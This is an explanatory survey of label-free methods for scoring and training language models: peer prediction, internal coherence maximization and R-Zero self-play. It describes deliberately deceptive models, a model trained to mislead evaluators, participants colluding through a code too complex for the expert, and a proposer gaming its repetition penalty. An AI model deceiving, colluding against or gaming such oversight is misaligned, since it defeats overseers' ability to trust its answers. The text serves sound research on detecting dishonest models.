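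The operator repeats this for every pair of participants and every expert and adds up the results. If reading the source's answer raises the probability of the target's answer from 0.2 to 0.5, the source's score rises by log(0.5/0.2) = 0.92. If the probability falls from 0.2 to 0.1, the score drops by 0.69.

The expert can be given its own reward, the sum of the two log-probabilities. The logarithmic score is proper, so an expert trained on this reward would do best by reporting its true probabilities. The experiments did not use this reward, because Qiu and colleagues considered small models unlikely to deceive.

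For written answers, the expert first sees three earlier questions with both participants' answers, to learn how each of them writes. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its successive words or word fragments, so it is extremely small. In the paper's example, reading the source's answer lowers the log-probability of the target's answer from −309.0 to −325.4. This makes the target's exact text about 13 million times less probable, and the source loses 16.4 points.

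### What the theorems assume

The first theorem is the earlier result that, under a common prior, answering honestly, meaning giving one's own answer, is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives a higher reward. The experts must share the prior too, but the operator doesn't need to know it.

In the hotel example, if Ana writes "noisy", an expert who knows the guests' common prior raises the probability that Ben will write "noisy" from 30% to 67%. If she writes "quiet", the expert lowers it from 30% to 14%. If Ana heard noise, she thinks there is a 67% chance that Ben did too, so she expects a score of 0.29 if she is honest and −0.43 if she lies.

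Subtracting the earlier log-probability doesn't change Ana's best report, because she can't affect that probability. But the subtraction removes the reward for empty agreement. If every participant always gives the same answer, the expert predicts it equally well with or without the source, so everyone scores zero. Under Miller and colleagues' rule, raters who all wrote "good" earned more than honest raters.

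The proof that no equilibrium scores higher than honest reporting uses the data processing inequality. Altering an answer without learning anything new cannot make it more informative about other people's answers. At any equilibrium, a source's average score against a target is the mutual information between their reports, which cannot exceed the mutual information between their real opinions. A group that swaps the names of the answers loses no information, so it scores as high as an honest group, as it does under Kong's determinant payment.

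The theorem doesn't guarantee that the score ranks participants correctly. With a common prior, two participants' answers raise each other's probability by the same factor. An ideal expert would therefore give both participants identical scores on every question, even if one knew the subject and the other was guessing. The better reasoner in the circle puzzle would lose its advantage. Qiu and colleagues report that the score often distinguishes an honest model from a deceptive one in panels of two. If so, the theorem doesn't explain that success, which comes from the ways real experts differ from the ideal one.

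Qiu and colleagues call the common prior unrealistic, since developers train models on different data, and their second theorem does without it. Each participant and expert now has a prior of its own, an independent draw from a single population of priors. The theorem requires two limits:

- I₀ is the largest pointwise mutual information, positive or negative, that any of these priors gives to a pair of answers.
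- L₀ is the largest difference between the log-probabilities that two priors give to the same answer.

Honesty is then an approximate equilibrium, meaning that no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by lying. This holds with probability 1 − δ if the numbers of participants and of experts are each at least

(16 (I₀ + L₀) / ε) × log [(I₀ + L₀) / ε + |A| / δ]

where |A| is the number of possible answers. Suppose a question has four options and every agent always gives each option at least a 1% chance. I₀ and L₀ are then at most about 4.6 each. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the formula asks for about 7,500 participants and as many experts. One step of the proof has ε² in place of ε, which would require more. Qiu and colleagues' experiments had 2 to 16 participants and at most six experts. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so smaller panels may work, but only experiments can show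 that they do.

### Undoing deceptive training

Qiu and colleagues assembled 37,079 questions in 85 domains, including mathematics, medicine, law and general knowledge, and asked for written answers to all of them. They used the answer keys only to measure accuracy.

The researchers first deliberately lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, by fine-tuning it on 50,000 deceptive answers. Its accuracy fell from 50.8% to between 34% and 43%, depending on how long the training lasted. To restore it, they had four copies of Llama-3.1-8B answer the questions, one of them with instructions to deceive. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, which has 135 million parameters. They then used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the less accurate model to prefer the high-scoring answer in each pair to the low-scoring one.

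| Steps of deceptive training | Accuracy afterwards | Accuracy after repair | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43.1% | 47.7% | 60% |
| 5,000 | 37.5% | 44.1% | 50% |
| 7,000 | 34.2% | 43.2% | 54% |

The gains had levelled off by the end, so longer training would probably not have recovered the rest. Repair worked less well when a model's 1-to-10 grades for each answer replaced the peer-prediction scores, even when the grader was Mistral-7B, which is about fifty times larger than SmolLM-135M.

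The result shows that a tiny expert can supply a useful training signal for a much larger model. But three of the four copies were trying to answer correctly, so the honest answers were also in the majority. Qiu and colleagues note that the same training changed undamaged models very little. The experiment therefore shows that the score can remove a habit of lying that the researchers had planted, but not whether it can draw out knowledge that an ordinary model does not already show in its answers.

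### Ranking models without planted deception

That the training barely affected undamaged models suggested to Qiu and colleagues that the score might already rank them sensibly. They compared Llama-3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, using Mistral-7B as the expert. Larger models received higher average scores overall. Scores and accuracy agreed much better in some subjects than in others, as these correlations over models and domains show:

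| Subject | Correlation between score and accuracy |
|---|---|
| Biology | 0.82 |
| Mathematics | 0.80 |
| Physics | 0.75 |
| All science, technology and mathematics | 0.66 |
| All other subjects | 0.33 |
| Humanities | 0.02 |
| General knowledge | −0.56 |

In general knowledge, models with higher scores tended to be less accurate. A plausible reason is that the mistakes people and models make vary by subject. A slip in a long calculation can produce almost any number, so two models that reach the same result are probably both right. General knowledge questions often have a popular wrong answer, which models can share.

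The method takes about two to three times as much computing time as a grader. With two eight-billion-parameter participants and a seven-billion-parameter expert, scoring about 37,000 questions took 20 to 80 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 10 to 30 hours for a grader of the same size assessing one model.

### Why weaker experts did better

The most surprising experiments concern the size of the expert. The participants on each panel were copies of one model, with 2, 8 or 27 billion parameters, and differed only in whether their instructions asked for honest or deceptive answers. Qiu and colleagues compared how well a participant's score predicted its instructions with how well grades from a model of the same size as the expert predicted them.

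Grades did worse than random guessing when the participants were 5 to 20 times larger than the grader. Small graders were lenient. In one set of tests, a 360-million-parameter grader's average grade was above 9 out of 10 in every domain. Peer prediction, by contrast, became more reliable as the expert became smaller relative to the participants, and it outperformed the grader when the gap was wide. The 135-million-parameter expert identified deceptive answers better than a seven-billion-parameter grader did. Adding participants also helped, as did adding experts, provided that the smaller experts had more weight.

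Evidence for the trend is limited at size ratios above 100, because the tests included only one such pairing, the 27-billion-parameter participants with the smallest expert. The two smallest experts were SmolLM models and the four larger ones were Qwen models, so part of the trend may come from model family rather than size.

Qiu and colleagues explain the effect by analogy with a trial, in which the expert is a juror, the target is a defendant and the source is an informant. A juror who can work out what happened hardly needs the informant, but one who can't must rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and a dishonest one does a lot of damage.

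Suppose a strong expert already gives the target's answer a 90% probability, and reading an honest source raises this to 95% while a lie lowers it to 85%. The honest source scores 0.05 and the liar scores -0.06. A weak expert might start at 25% and move to 60% or 10%. The honest source then scores 0.88 and the liar scores -0.92, so the gap is much easier to distinguish from noise.

There must be a limit to this, because an expert that can't connect the two answers at all gives every source a score of zero. A simpler possible explanation is that a small expert favours the honest copies because their texts overlap, without understanding the question. Even very small language models predict a phrase more confidently after reading it, and two honest copies of one model tend to make the same argument in similar words, while a copy told to lie has to depart from that argument. Comparing the scores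 with a plain measure of textual overlap would help tell the two explanations apart.

If the juror explanation is correct, the method should work for answers that differ in wording but not in substance, but if the score mainly reflects overlap, it rewards whatever most of the panel writes.

### Instructed lies and real ones

In most of these experiments, the researchers prompted for false but extremely convincing answers, then used a second pass to remove any caveats that might reveal the deception. This is a clean test because the researchers know which answers are lies, and the deceptive participants have the same abilities as the honest ones. The deception that worries developers differs from this in several ways.

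A participant instructed to lie lies about everything, so a score averaged over many questions soon exposes it. A model that lies only about its own safety would look honest on nearly all questions. The instructed liars also each invented their own falsehoods, whereas models that had learned to flatter users would tend to give the same wrong answer, because they would all be agreeing with the same user. Finally, the instructed liars weren't trying to raise their scores.

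Qiu and colleagues address part of this with MisleadLM, a model that became deceptive through ordinary training on human feedback, which Wen and colleagues studied. When it answered alongside honest models from other families, weak experts again identified the deceptive answers better than strong ones did. This is better evidence than the instructed lies provide, but MisleadLM had learned to convince human evaluators rather than to help an expert predict other models' answers. A model trained against the peer-prediction score itself would be a harder test.

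In *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*, Robertson and Koyejo (2025) studied attacks on label-free scores in a preregistered experiment. They argue that an overseer should replace logarithms with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between how often each pair of answers occurs together and how often it would occur if the answers were unrelated. For the two hotel guests, all four pairs differ by 0.11, so the total variation is 0.22. This equals their average score under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the actual agreement.

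The overseer model estimates total variation by judging whether two responses are related, not how good they are. The score is the fraction of real pairs it judges related minus the fraction of mismatched pairs it judges related. No single comparison can contribute more than one point, whereas one unlucky piece of text can lower a source's score by 16 points or more under the logarithmic score. Under attack, the new score distinguished good from bad responses with an AUC (the probability that a good response outscores a bad one) of 0.70 to 0.77, while other methods could fall towards the chance level of 0.5. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) builds on such scores to compare models question by question without an answer key.

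### When most of the panel lies

The theorems cover one participant who lies while the others are honest. In an appendix, Qiu and colleagues varied the number of liars among four copies of Llama-3.1-8B. When Mistral-7B was the expert, a single liar scored below the honest participants, but two or three liars scored above them. When the expert was the 360-million-parameter model, honest participants did better with one or two liars, and the results were mixed with three.

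The researchers also compared each participant's score for honesty with the score it would have received for lying while the rest of the panel stayed the same. With the small expert, honesty scored higher on average whatever the number of liars. This is compatible with the earlier result because participants on one panel have different targets. An honest participant among three liars has only liars to help predict, while each liar has one honest target. A model in training might therefore have an incentive to be honest in a dishonest panel, but an operator who ranked the same panel by score could put the liars first.

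These liars did not coordinate, so the experiment shows how the score treats a dishonest majority, not whether models would collude on their own. A simplified panel shows what a common lie could do. Four participants answer a question with four options, and the expert, which knows nothing about the subject, gives each option 25%. After reading a source's answer, it gives 70% to the target choosing the same option and 10% to each of the others. A match then earns the source 1.03 and a mismatch costs it 0.92. The average scores against the other three participants are:

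| Panel | Participant with the right answer | Participant with a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Four right | 1.03 | |
| Three right, one wrong | 0.38 | −0.92 |
| Two right, two with the same wrong answer | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| One right, three with the same wrong answer | −0.92 | 0.38 |
| One right, three with different wrong answers | −0.92 | −0.92 |
| Four with the same wrong answer | | 1.03 |

If everyone tells the same lie, it therefore scores as well as the truth and much better than separate lies. An expert that knew something about the subject would change these numbers, since it would expect the right answer in advance, but the experiments favour experts that know little.

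Participants much stronger than the expert could also collude by agreeing on a code. The gap in ability that helped the expert against instructed liars would then help the participants. For example, they could end every answer with a number computed from the wording of the question by a rule too complicated for the expert. The expert could not predict the number from the question alone, but after reading one answer it would expect the same number in all the others. Every participant would then collect a reward unrelated to the truth. The first theorem rules this out by assuming that the expert shares the participants' knowledge of how answers arise. An expert with that knowledge would predict the number beforehand, so nobody would gain.

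Copies of one model could do this without communicating. Qiu and colleagues suggest making the panel large and diverse and including people in it. They describe this as a heuristic, not a robust solution.

### Misconceptions that every model shares

Models can agree on a wrong answer without colluding. If every participant believes that the rolling circle turns three times, answering honestly is an equilibrium that produces the wrong answer. The theorems define honesty as reporting one's own answer, so they still hold here.

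The circle puzzle also shows what happens when a few participants know the correct answer, "four". Suppose the expert thinks any given participant has a 20% chance of answering "four", and that it raises this to 40% after reading one answer of "four" and lowers it to 15% after reading "three". On average, a participant who knows the answer and shares these beliefs earns 0.10 by saying "four" and loses 0.08 by saying "three". Such a participant does better by answering correctly because knowing the answer is evidence that others know it too.

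But that is an average over questions that differ in how many participants know the answer. If only two of ten participants say "four" on this question, they average −0.18 each, while the eight who say "three" average −0.02. Ranking the answers to this question alone would put the wrong one first. Training on pairs of high- and low-scoring answers, as in the experiment with the damaged model, would teach the model to prefer "three".

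How often this happens depends on how much models' errors overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question incorrectly on a multiple-choice benchmark, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%. Weaker models in the vote may account for part of the shortfall. Some of the shared errors could also be faults in the answer key, like those Ansari and colleagues found in physics benchmarks.

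Using better models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were substantially more alike among accurate models, and among models that shared a developer or underlying architecture. Using models from several developers is therefore sensible but not enough. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten models acting as judges, which together provided about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. The dependence was even stronger among the most accurate frontier judges, including those from different providers.

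The same arithmetic limits how much a larger panel can add. If every pair of judges has correlation ρ, then n judges are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.21, ten judges are worth 3.5 and a hundred are worth 4.6. The figure never exceeds 1/ρ, or 4.8, however large the panel. The formula describes votes rather than peer-prediction scores, but in both cases additional models with the same misconceptions provide little new evidence.

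Agreement between models can still be very informative when their errors are less alike. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) used several models to help select the best of twelve candidate solutions written by one strong model, Qwen3-235B. Choosing by agreement across models beat the alternatives, including choosing the strong model's most common answer. On the benchmark with the largest gain, choosing by agreement was right 56.7% of the time, against 36.7% for the strong model's most common answer. The improvement came from the models making different errors, and their shared errors limited accuracy.

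These results fit Qiu and colleagues' correlations, in which the score follows accuracy closely in mathematics and physics but fails on general knowledge. They also fit Denisov-Blanch and colleagues' finding that polling models did not reliably improve truthfulness. The safety report from the beginning is probably closer to general knowledge than to a calculation, because reviewers with similar training may all accept the same hidden assumption.

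Qiu and colleagues recommend using questions with known answers to choose an expert, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using them to choose a voting rule. Such questions show whether agreement is a good guide in a subject as a whole, but they can't reveal a misconception about a question that nobody has answered. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that information unrelated to anything the other participants know earns no reward, the problem that Zhang and Chen identified for signals. A large and varied panel helps only to the extent that the model can't be sure it is the only one with the information.

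## Labels inferred from one model's own consistency

A panel of models adds little when its members make the same mistakes. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduces internal coherence maximization (ICM), which compares a single model's answers to many different questions with one another and needs no human labels.

ICM starts from a pretrained model, which has learned to predict text but has not been trained further as an assistant. The model has already encountered concepts like mathematical correctness and harmlessness in human writing. The operator searches for true-or-false labels for a few thousand statements, such that the model can predict each label from all the others and no two labels contradict each other, and then trains the model on those labels.

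### The score

For a set of labels D, the score is

U(D) = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled statements) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a statement, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label when its prompt contains all the other labelled statements. Wen and colleagues call the sum mutual predictability. I(D) counts the contradictions, and α, usually 50, sets the weight of predictability relative to contradictions. Labels contradict each other if they mark two different answers to the same mathematics problem as true, or if they rank response A above response B and also B above A.

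Mutual predictability alone can favour giving every statement the same label, because a model that has read a hundred statements labelled "true" will tend to predict "true" for the next one. Qiu, Carroll and Allen's score does not reward such agreement, but ICM has to rely on the rules against contradiction to prevent it. When Wen and colleagues removed the rules, the search almost always gave every response the same label on a set of paired responses, but rarely did so on questions about common misconceptions.

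### Four statements

The paper illustrates the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests (cheating the automatic checks on a program) is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

Statements 1 and 2 need opposite labels, and so do 3 and 4, which leaves four of the sixteen possible labellings. Suppose α is 50 and the model gives the probabilities below. The last row shows a labelling that breaks the rules.

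| Labels of statements 1 to 4 | Probability of each label given the other three | 50 × mutual predictability | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false, true, false, true | 90% | −21.1 | 0 | −21.1 |
| true, false, true, false | 70% | −71.3 | 0 | −71.3 |
| false, true, true, false | 40% | −183.3 | 0 | −183.3 |
| true, true, true, true | 95% | −10.3 | 4 | −14.3 |

The first labelling favours both honesty and correct code. Each label helps predict the others because all four follow from one idea of harmlessness. The second labelling reverses every label and is just as consistent, but it scores lower because it conflicts with the meanings of "harmless" and "true" that the model has learned. Kong's determinant payment cannot distinguish the two labellings.

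The labelling with two contradictory pairs still scores highest, even though the formula counts each pair in both orders, because a contradiction lowers the score only slightly when α is 50. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score left many contradictions in practice, so their search also fixes them directly.

### The search

There are too many possible labellings to try them all, so ICM builds up a good one step by step.

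1. Give eight statements random labels and repair any contradictions.
2. Pick a statement, with strong preference for unlabelled ones that share a question with a labelled one. Labelled statements can come up again, which allows the search to correct earlier mistakes.
3. Give it the label that the model finds most probable after reading the other labelled statements.
4. If this creates a contradiction, try every consistent pair of labels for the two statements and keep the pair with the highest score.
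5. Keep the change if the total score rises. If the score changes by a negative amount Δ, keep the change with probability exp(Δ/T).

T starts at 10 and falls as the search proceeds, so the search becomes more selective. It initially accepts 61% of changes that lower the score by 5, but only 2% at step 1,000. This method, simulated annealing, helps the search escape a poor starting point. Even when Wen and colleagues made all the initial labels wrong, final accuracy fell only moderately.

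### Comparison with human labels

Wen and colleagues used ICM to label between 2,048 and 2,560 statements from each of three benchmarks. GSM8K contains solutions to school mathematics problems, TruthfulQA contains answers that may repeat popular misconceptions, and Alpaca contains pairs of responses to users' requests. The fourth task, which models do much better than people, was to decide which of two blog posts a man had written. The researchers used Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and Llama 3.1 70B for the other tasks, and tested the models on separate items. The table gives the percent accuracy of models that learned from each of three sources of labels.

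| Task | Answer key or human labels | GPT-4o's labels | ICM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 78.1 (key) | 75.1 | 77.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 92.0 (key) | 81.9 | 90.9 |
| Alpaca | 65.5 (human) | 65.2 | 68.0 |
| Author of blog post | 80.5 (key) | 77.0 | 79.7 |

On Alpaca, each training item had one person's label, while the test used the majority view of four people. The model trained on ICM's labels therefore predicted the majority's preferences better than the model trained on the human labels. On the blog posts, five human annotators were right about 60% of the time.

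Wen and colleagues found that models learned more from ICM's labels, despite their errors, than from true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. They suggest that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. If so, ICM's mistakes would also tend to fit that understanding, which would make them harder to notice.

### Simpler methods

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues, in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* (2026), tested how much of this success depends on ICM's search. They had a model label some statements, put those labels in the prompt for the next batch, and enforced consistency after each round. Prompting with the resulting labels closed 83% to 100% of the gap between an unaided model and one given many correctly labelled examples. Fine-tuning on such labels closed 91% to 99% of the corresponding gap. Even examples with random labels closed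 53% to 93% of the prompting gap, apparently because they show the model what kind of task it faces.

The original results also have some flaws. On TruthfulQA, the consistency rule used the answer key. For example, four answers to one question named London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg as the biggest European city that does not host a national government. The key marks all four as wrong, so the rule required them to share a label. A model that recognised one of them as wrong then got the other three right automatically. The prompts also ended with a stray space, which made the unaided models look worse than they were.

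Shrivastava and colleagues could not reproduce two of the results with the original code and settings. On Alpaca, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before the search had labelled 256 statements. On the blog posts, it peaked at about 65% and fell to 60%. Without an answer key, an operator would not know when to stop the search. The search is also slow because each step recalculates the probability of every label so far. Labelling 256 statements with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, whereas the simpler method labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes.

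Fine-tuning on correct labels gained about 10 percentage points when the training set grew from 2,000 statements to about 30,000. The simpler methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues did not test ICM at this size, but they expect large training runs to teach a model new things, which a method that only draws out existing knowledge cannot do.

### An assistant trained without human labels

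Wen and colleagues also applied ICM to Claude 4 Sonnet, a model Anthropic released in 2025. Each of their 5,000 examples contained two responses and a claim that one was "more helpful, harmless, and honest" than the other. The examples were too long to fit together in one prompt, so the researchers split them into groups, trained a copy of the model on all but one group, used it to relabel that group, and repeated the process.

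They trained one reward model on the resulting labels and another on Anthropic's production-grade human labels, then used each to train an assistant through 250,000 episodes of reinforcement learning. A reward model based on the stronger Claude 4 Opus gave the two assistants' answers equal scores on average. The assistant trained without human labels did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code. Because a model judged the answers, the comparison does not show which assistant people would find more truthful.

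The two reward models differed more when Wen and colleagues tested them directly, and the one trained on human labels was more accurate on average. It reached 66% accuracy on two hard sets of comparisons where most reward models scored close to chance. For the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, ICM's labels were slightly better than the human ones.

People still decided what the labels meant by writing the phrase about helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty. Wen and colleagues say people must also check that the model interprets such instructions as intended.

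### Where the supervision comes from

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) argues that the supervision in methods like ICM comes from pretraining. The model has learned from its training data which answers tend to go together, and a search for coherent answers draws on that knowledge.

They define the coherence of a set of answers as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set. This probability is that of the first answer, times that of the second given the first, and so on. The negative of this logarithm, in base 2, is the number of bits needed to encode the answers for someone who has the model. A set that follows a familiar rule takes few bits. Preferring short descriptions is a standard form of regularization, which penalizes complicated hypotheses to keep a learner from fitting chance patterns in its data.

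Qiu and colleagues prove a bound on how far accuracy on N randomly chosen, checked answers can differ from accuracy on all the answers. With probability 1 − δ, the difference is at most

√[(2L + log₂ e + log₂(1/δ)) / 2N]

where L is the description length in bits. With 1,000 checked answers and δ of 5%, the difference is at most 11 percentage points if L is 10, and at most 32 if L is 100. The guarantee thus needs some correct answers as well as coherence. It is most useful when the model already finds the true set of answers probable, and Qiu and colleagues conclude that a pretrained model is the best starting point available.

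The theorem gives only a worst-case lower bound on accuracy, and the paper does not include experiments comparing coherence with other forms of regularization. ICM also maximizes coherence without checking any answers. It may be equivalent to the method the theorem covers, because the pretrained model already reflects its training data, but this is a conjecture.

ICM's measure also differs slightly from coherence, since it predicts each label from all the others rather than only from earlier ones. Qiu and colleagues illustrate coherence with a model that predicts which sauces someone has on burgers and fries. The model gives a 30% chance of mayonnaise on both. It gives 17.5% to each of four other combinations, which pair mustard or another sauce on burgers with ketchup or another sauce on fries. Mayonnaise on both is the most coherent answer, although mayonnaise is the least likely sauce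 for either food alone.

Suppose instead that the chance of mayonnaise on both is only 2% and that each of the four other possible combinations has a 24.5% chance. Mayonnaise on both now scores lower than the others on coherence. It still scores highest on ICM's measure, because mayonnaise on one food makes it certain on the other, while mustard on the burger leaves two possibilities for the fries. ICM's measure can therefore give a higher score to answers that support one another even if they are improbable as a whole. Qiu and colleagues argue that the two measures nearly agree once there are enough labels that adding more barely changes the predictions. But if two rules each predict all the labels perfectly, only coherence takes into account which rule was more probable to begin with.

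### No second agent

Unlike peer prediction, ICM draws evidence from only one model and doesn't reward it for its labels, so there are no incentives or equilibria to analyse. The operator doesn't have to worry about a panel colluding or assume a common prior. But there are no answers from others to expose a mistake that the model makes consistently, and the score doesn't penalise a model for deliberately giving a consistent set of false labels.

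The theory also allows for honest mistakes of this kind. Qiu and colleagues consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be coherent. They reply that most false views conflict with much else that a pretrained model has learned, which lowers their probability. This works only if the truth is more coherent, by the model's probabilities, than the model's typical answers. Otherwise the search may settle on a false but coherent view. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether pretraining is enough to single out the truth.

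An experiment by Qiu and colleagues shows how coherence can favour something other than accuracy. They had Claude 3.5 Haiku repeatedly rewrite its answers to 12 scientific and 4 emotional questions, each time letting it see its other answers. The scientific answers gradually took on the style of the emotional ones, until an answer about photosynthesis described "a sacred invitation to explore the remarkable, infinite creativity of biochemical becoming". The researchers chose this set-up because it showed the effect most clearly, and two other set-ups gave less consistent results.

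### Consistent labels for the wrong concept

The search finds whatever concept makes the labels most predictable, which may not be the one the operator wants. Wen and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's idea of a good poem involves the sun. They say the method can elicit only concepts that are salient to the model, meaning those it readily uses to tell the items apart. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) applies ICM to moral judgements, where societies disagree and it is unclear which values are salient.

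Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested what happens when another concept is more salient than truth. They replaced ICM with repeated labelling, which takes less compute and omits the consistency step. They also tested probes, which look for a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. On GSM8K, they added a character who agreed with one of the two solutions, chosen at random, and the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 points. Extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2.

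When the researchers asked for the factual accuracy of a set of political statements, almost every method produced labels that matched the statements' political leaning better than their truth. The researchers also mixed mathematics with political opinions that have no correct answer. Repeated labelling then reached a consistent but unfounded view, marking every politically liberal answer as correct, according to the team's summary of the work, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026). Most methods were about as confident about the opinions as about the mathematics.

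The methods also have trouble when the events they must detect are rare. Canavan and colleagues trained them on sets of computer commands in which 99% or 100% were safe, then asked them to rank safe commands above malicious ones. Only one method, a probe trained on labelled comparisons of numbers instead of on the commands, had an AUC above 0.75. It scored 0.87 with the 70-billion-parameter Llama model but 0.67 with the smaller one.

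Canavan and colleagues could measure these failures because they had the correct labels. They warn that an operator who uses such a method to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice has no correct labels to check against, and may not discover that the method doesn't work until it fails catastrophically.

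## Training with questions on which solvers disagree

The mechanisms described so far reward or label answers to questions that people have already written. In *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes all the questions and is rewarded for those on which a second model's repeated answers disagree. The second model then trains on its own most common answers, which no person checks.

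### How R-Zero works

Huang and colleagues start with two copies of a pretrained model, one as the proposer and the other as the solver. Each round has four steps.

1. The proposer writes competition-style mathematics problems, and the solver answers each of them ten times.
2. The proposer earns a reward for problems on which the answers split. Group relative policy optimization, which Mytsyk and colleagues also used, makes such problems more likely.
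3. The trained proposer writes 8,000 new problems, and the solver answers each ten times. The operator keeps a problem if between three and seven of the answers match the most common one.
4. The solver trains on these problems. An answer earns 1 if it matches the most common answer from step 3 and 0 otherwise.

The proposer's reward is

1 − 2|p − 1/2|

where p is the share of the ten answers that match the most common one.

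| Ten answers | p | Reward | Kept for the solver |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 1.0 | 0 | no |
| Eight of one, two of another | 0.8 | 0.4 | no |
| Seven of one, three of another | 0.7 | 0.6 | yes |
| Five of one, five of another | 0.5 | 1 | yes |
| Three the same, seven scattered | 0.3 | 0.6 | yes |
| All different | 0.1 | 0.2 | no |

The proposer could collect high rewards by repeating one successful problem, so Huang and colleagues subtract a repetition penalty. They group similar problems in each batch using BLEU, which measures shared runs of words. Each problem's reward drops by its group's share of the batch, so a problem whose group fills a quarter of the batch loses 0.25. The total reward never falls below zero.

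The choice of one half comes from research on curricula, which suggests that a learner improves fastest on tasks it gets right about half the time. In that theory, p is the chance that the solver is right, whereas R-Zero uses the share of answers that match the most common one. The two are equal only if the most common answer is correct.

### What the solver gained

Three rounds of R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B's average score on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.58 to 49.07, a gain of 6.49 points. Training on questions from an untrained proposer gained only about 2.4 points, so most of the improvement came from the proposer's reward. The final score was 45.76 without the repetition penalty and 47.35 without the filter. Training the same model on labelled mathematics problems gave 48.99, about the same as R-Zero, and two rounds of R-Zero followed by the labelled problems gave 51.34.

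In the fourth round, the score fell to 46.52. A version with 0.6 billion parameters had already peaked after the first.

The labels got worse each round. Huang and colleagues sampled 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and used GPT-4o's answers as the key. The solver's majority answers matched the key on 79% of questions in the first round, 69% in the second and 63% in the third. The questions also got harder, since the first-round solver scored 59% on first-round questions and 47% on third-round questions. In a separate check with Gemini as the judge, label accuracy was 71%, 56%, 49% and 42% over four rounds. The two checks differ by as much as 14 points on the same round, but both show a steep decline.

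Bad labels don't fully explain the collapse. The smallest model began to decline when 71% of its labels were right, while the four-billion-parameter model was still improving with 49% right. Huang and colleagues suspect that training only on self-generated data also makes a model's outputs less varied.

### Ambiguous questions earn as much as hard ones

The reward depends only on how the solver's answers split, and answers can split for reasons other than difficulty. Suppose the proposer asks how many hours a journey takes if the train leaves at 6 and arrives at 8. If half the answers are 2 and half are 14, the question earns the full reward of 1. Asking for the result of an imaginary coin toss earns 0.75 on average if the solver picks each side half the time. A hard problem also earns 0.75 on average if the solver is right half the time and otherwise always makes the same mistake. No reward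 calculated only from the solver's answers can distinguish these questions, because they produce the same pattern of answers.

Huang and colleagues hoped the filter would also remove badly posed questions, because very low agreement often means the question is faulty. But a coin toss passes the filter 89% of the time, while a clear problem that the solver gets right nine times in ten passes only 7% of the time.

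Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, sampled 200 questions from each of five rounds of R-Zero and had GPT-5.6-Sol check whether each was valid, meaning that it had no missing conditions, contradictions or ambiguous definitions. The valid share fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. Only 27.6% of the fifth-round questions that passed the filter were valid, so the filter raised the share of invalid questions.

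To measure how much invalid questions hurt the solver, they took a set of 1,273 questions and had GPT-5.6-Sol repair the 507 invalid ones, changing the difficulty as little as possible. A model trained on the repaired set averaged 49.91 on the seven benchmarks, compared with 46.54 for one trained on the original set.

The proposer also got around the repetition penalty by rewording problems or changing their numbers. By the fifth round, three types of problem made up 59.5% of the solver's training questions. The BLEU comparison had split the most common type into 22 groups, and each group received only a small penalty.

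When Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for ten rounds, the average score fell to 34.60, below the untrained model's 46.17. By then, the solver's majority answer was right only 2% of the time, even on valid questions.

### How a majority vote entrenches an error

Majority voting improves a solver that is usually right. If the solver gives the correct answer 60% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, the majority of ten answers is correct about 73% of the time, with ties broken at random. Training therefore usually pushes the solver towards the correct answer. If the percentages are reversed, the majority is wrong about 73% of the time, and training usually makes the mistake more frequent. Once all ten answers repeat the mistake, the question gets no reward and is filtered out, so later rounds don't correct it.

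The proposer's reward is also highest where the labels are least reliable, because a five-five split gives no evidence about which answer is right. *Agent0* (Xia, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) kept R-Zero's reward but gave less weight in training to labels from split votes. It also gave the solver a tool for running code and rewarded the proposer for problems that made the solver use it. Qwen3-4B trained this way averaged 52.5 on the mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.1 when trained with R-Zero, though the tool alone raised the untrained model's average from 42.6 to 44.2.

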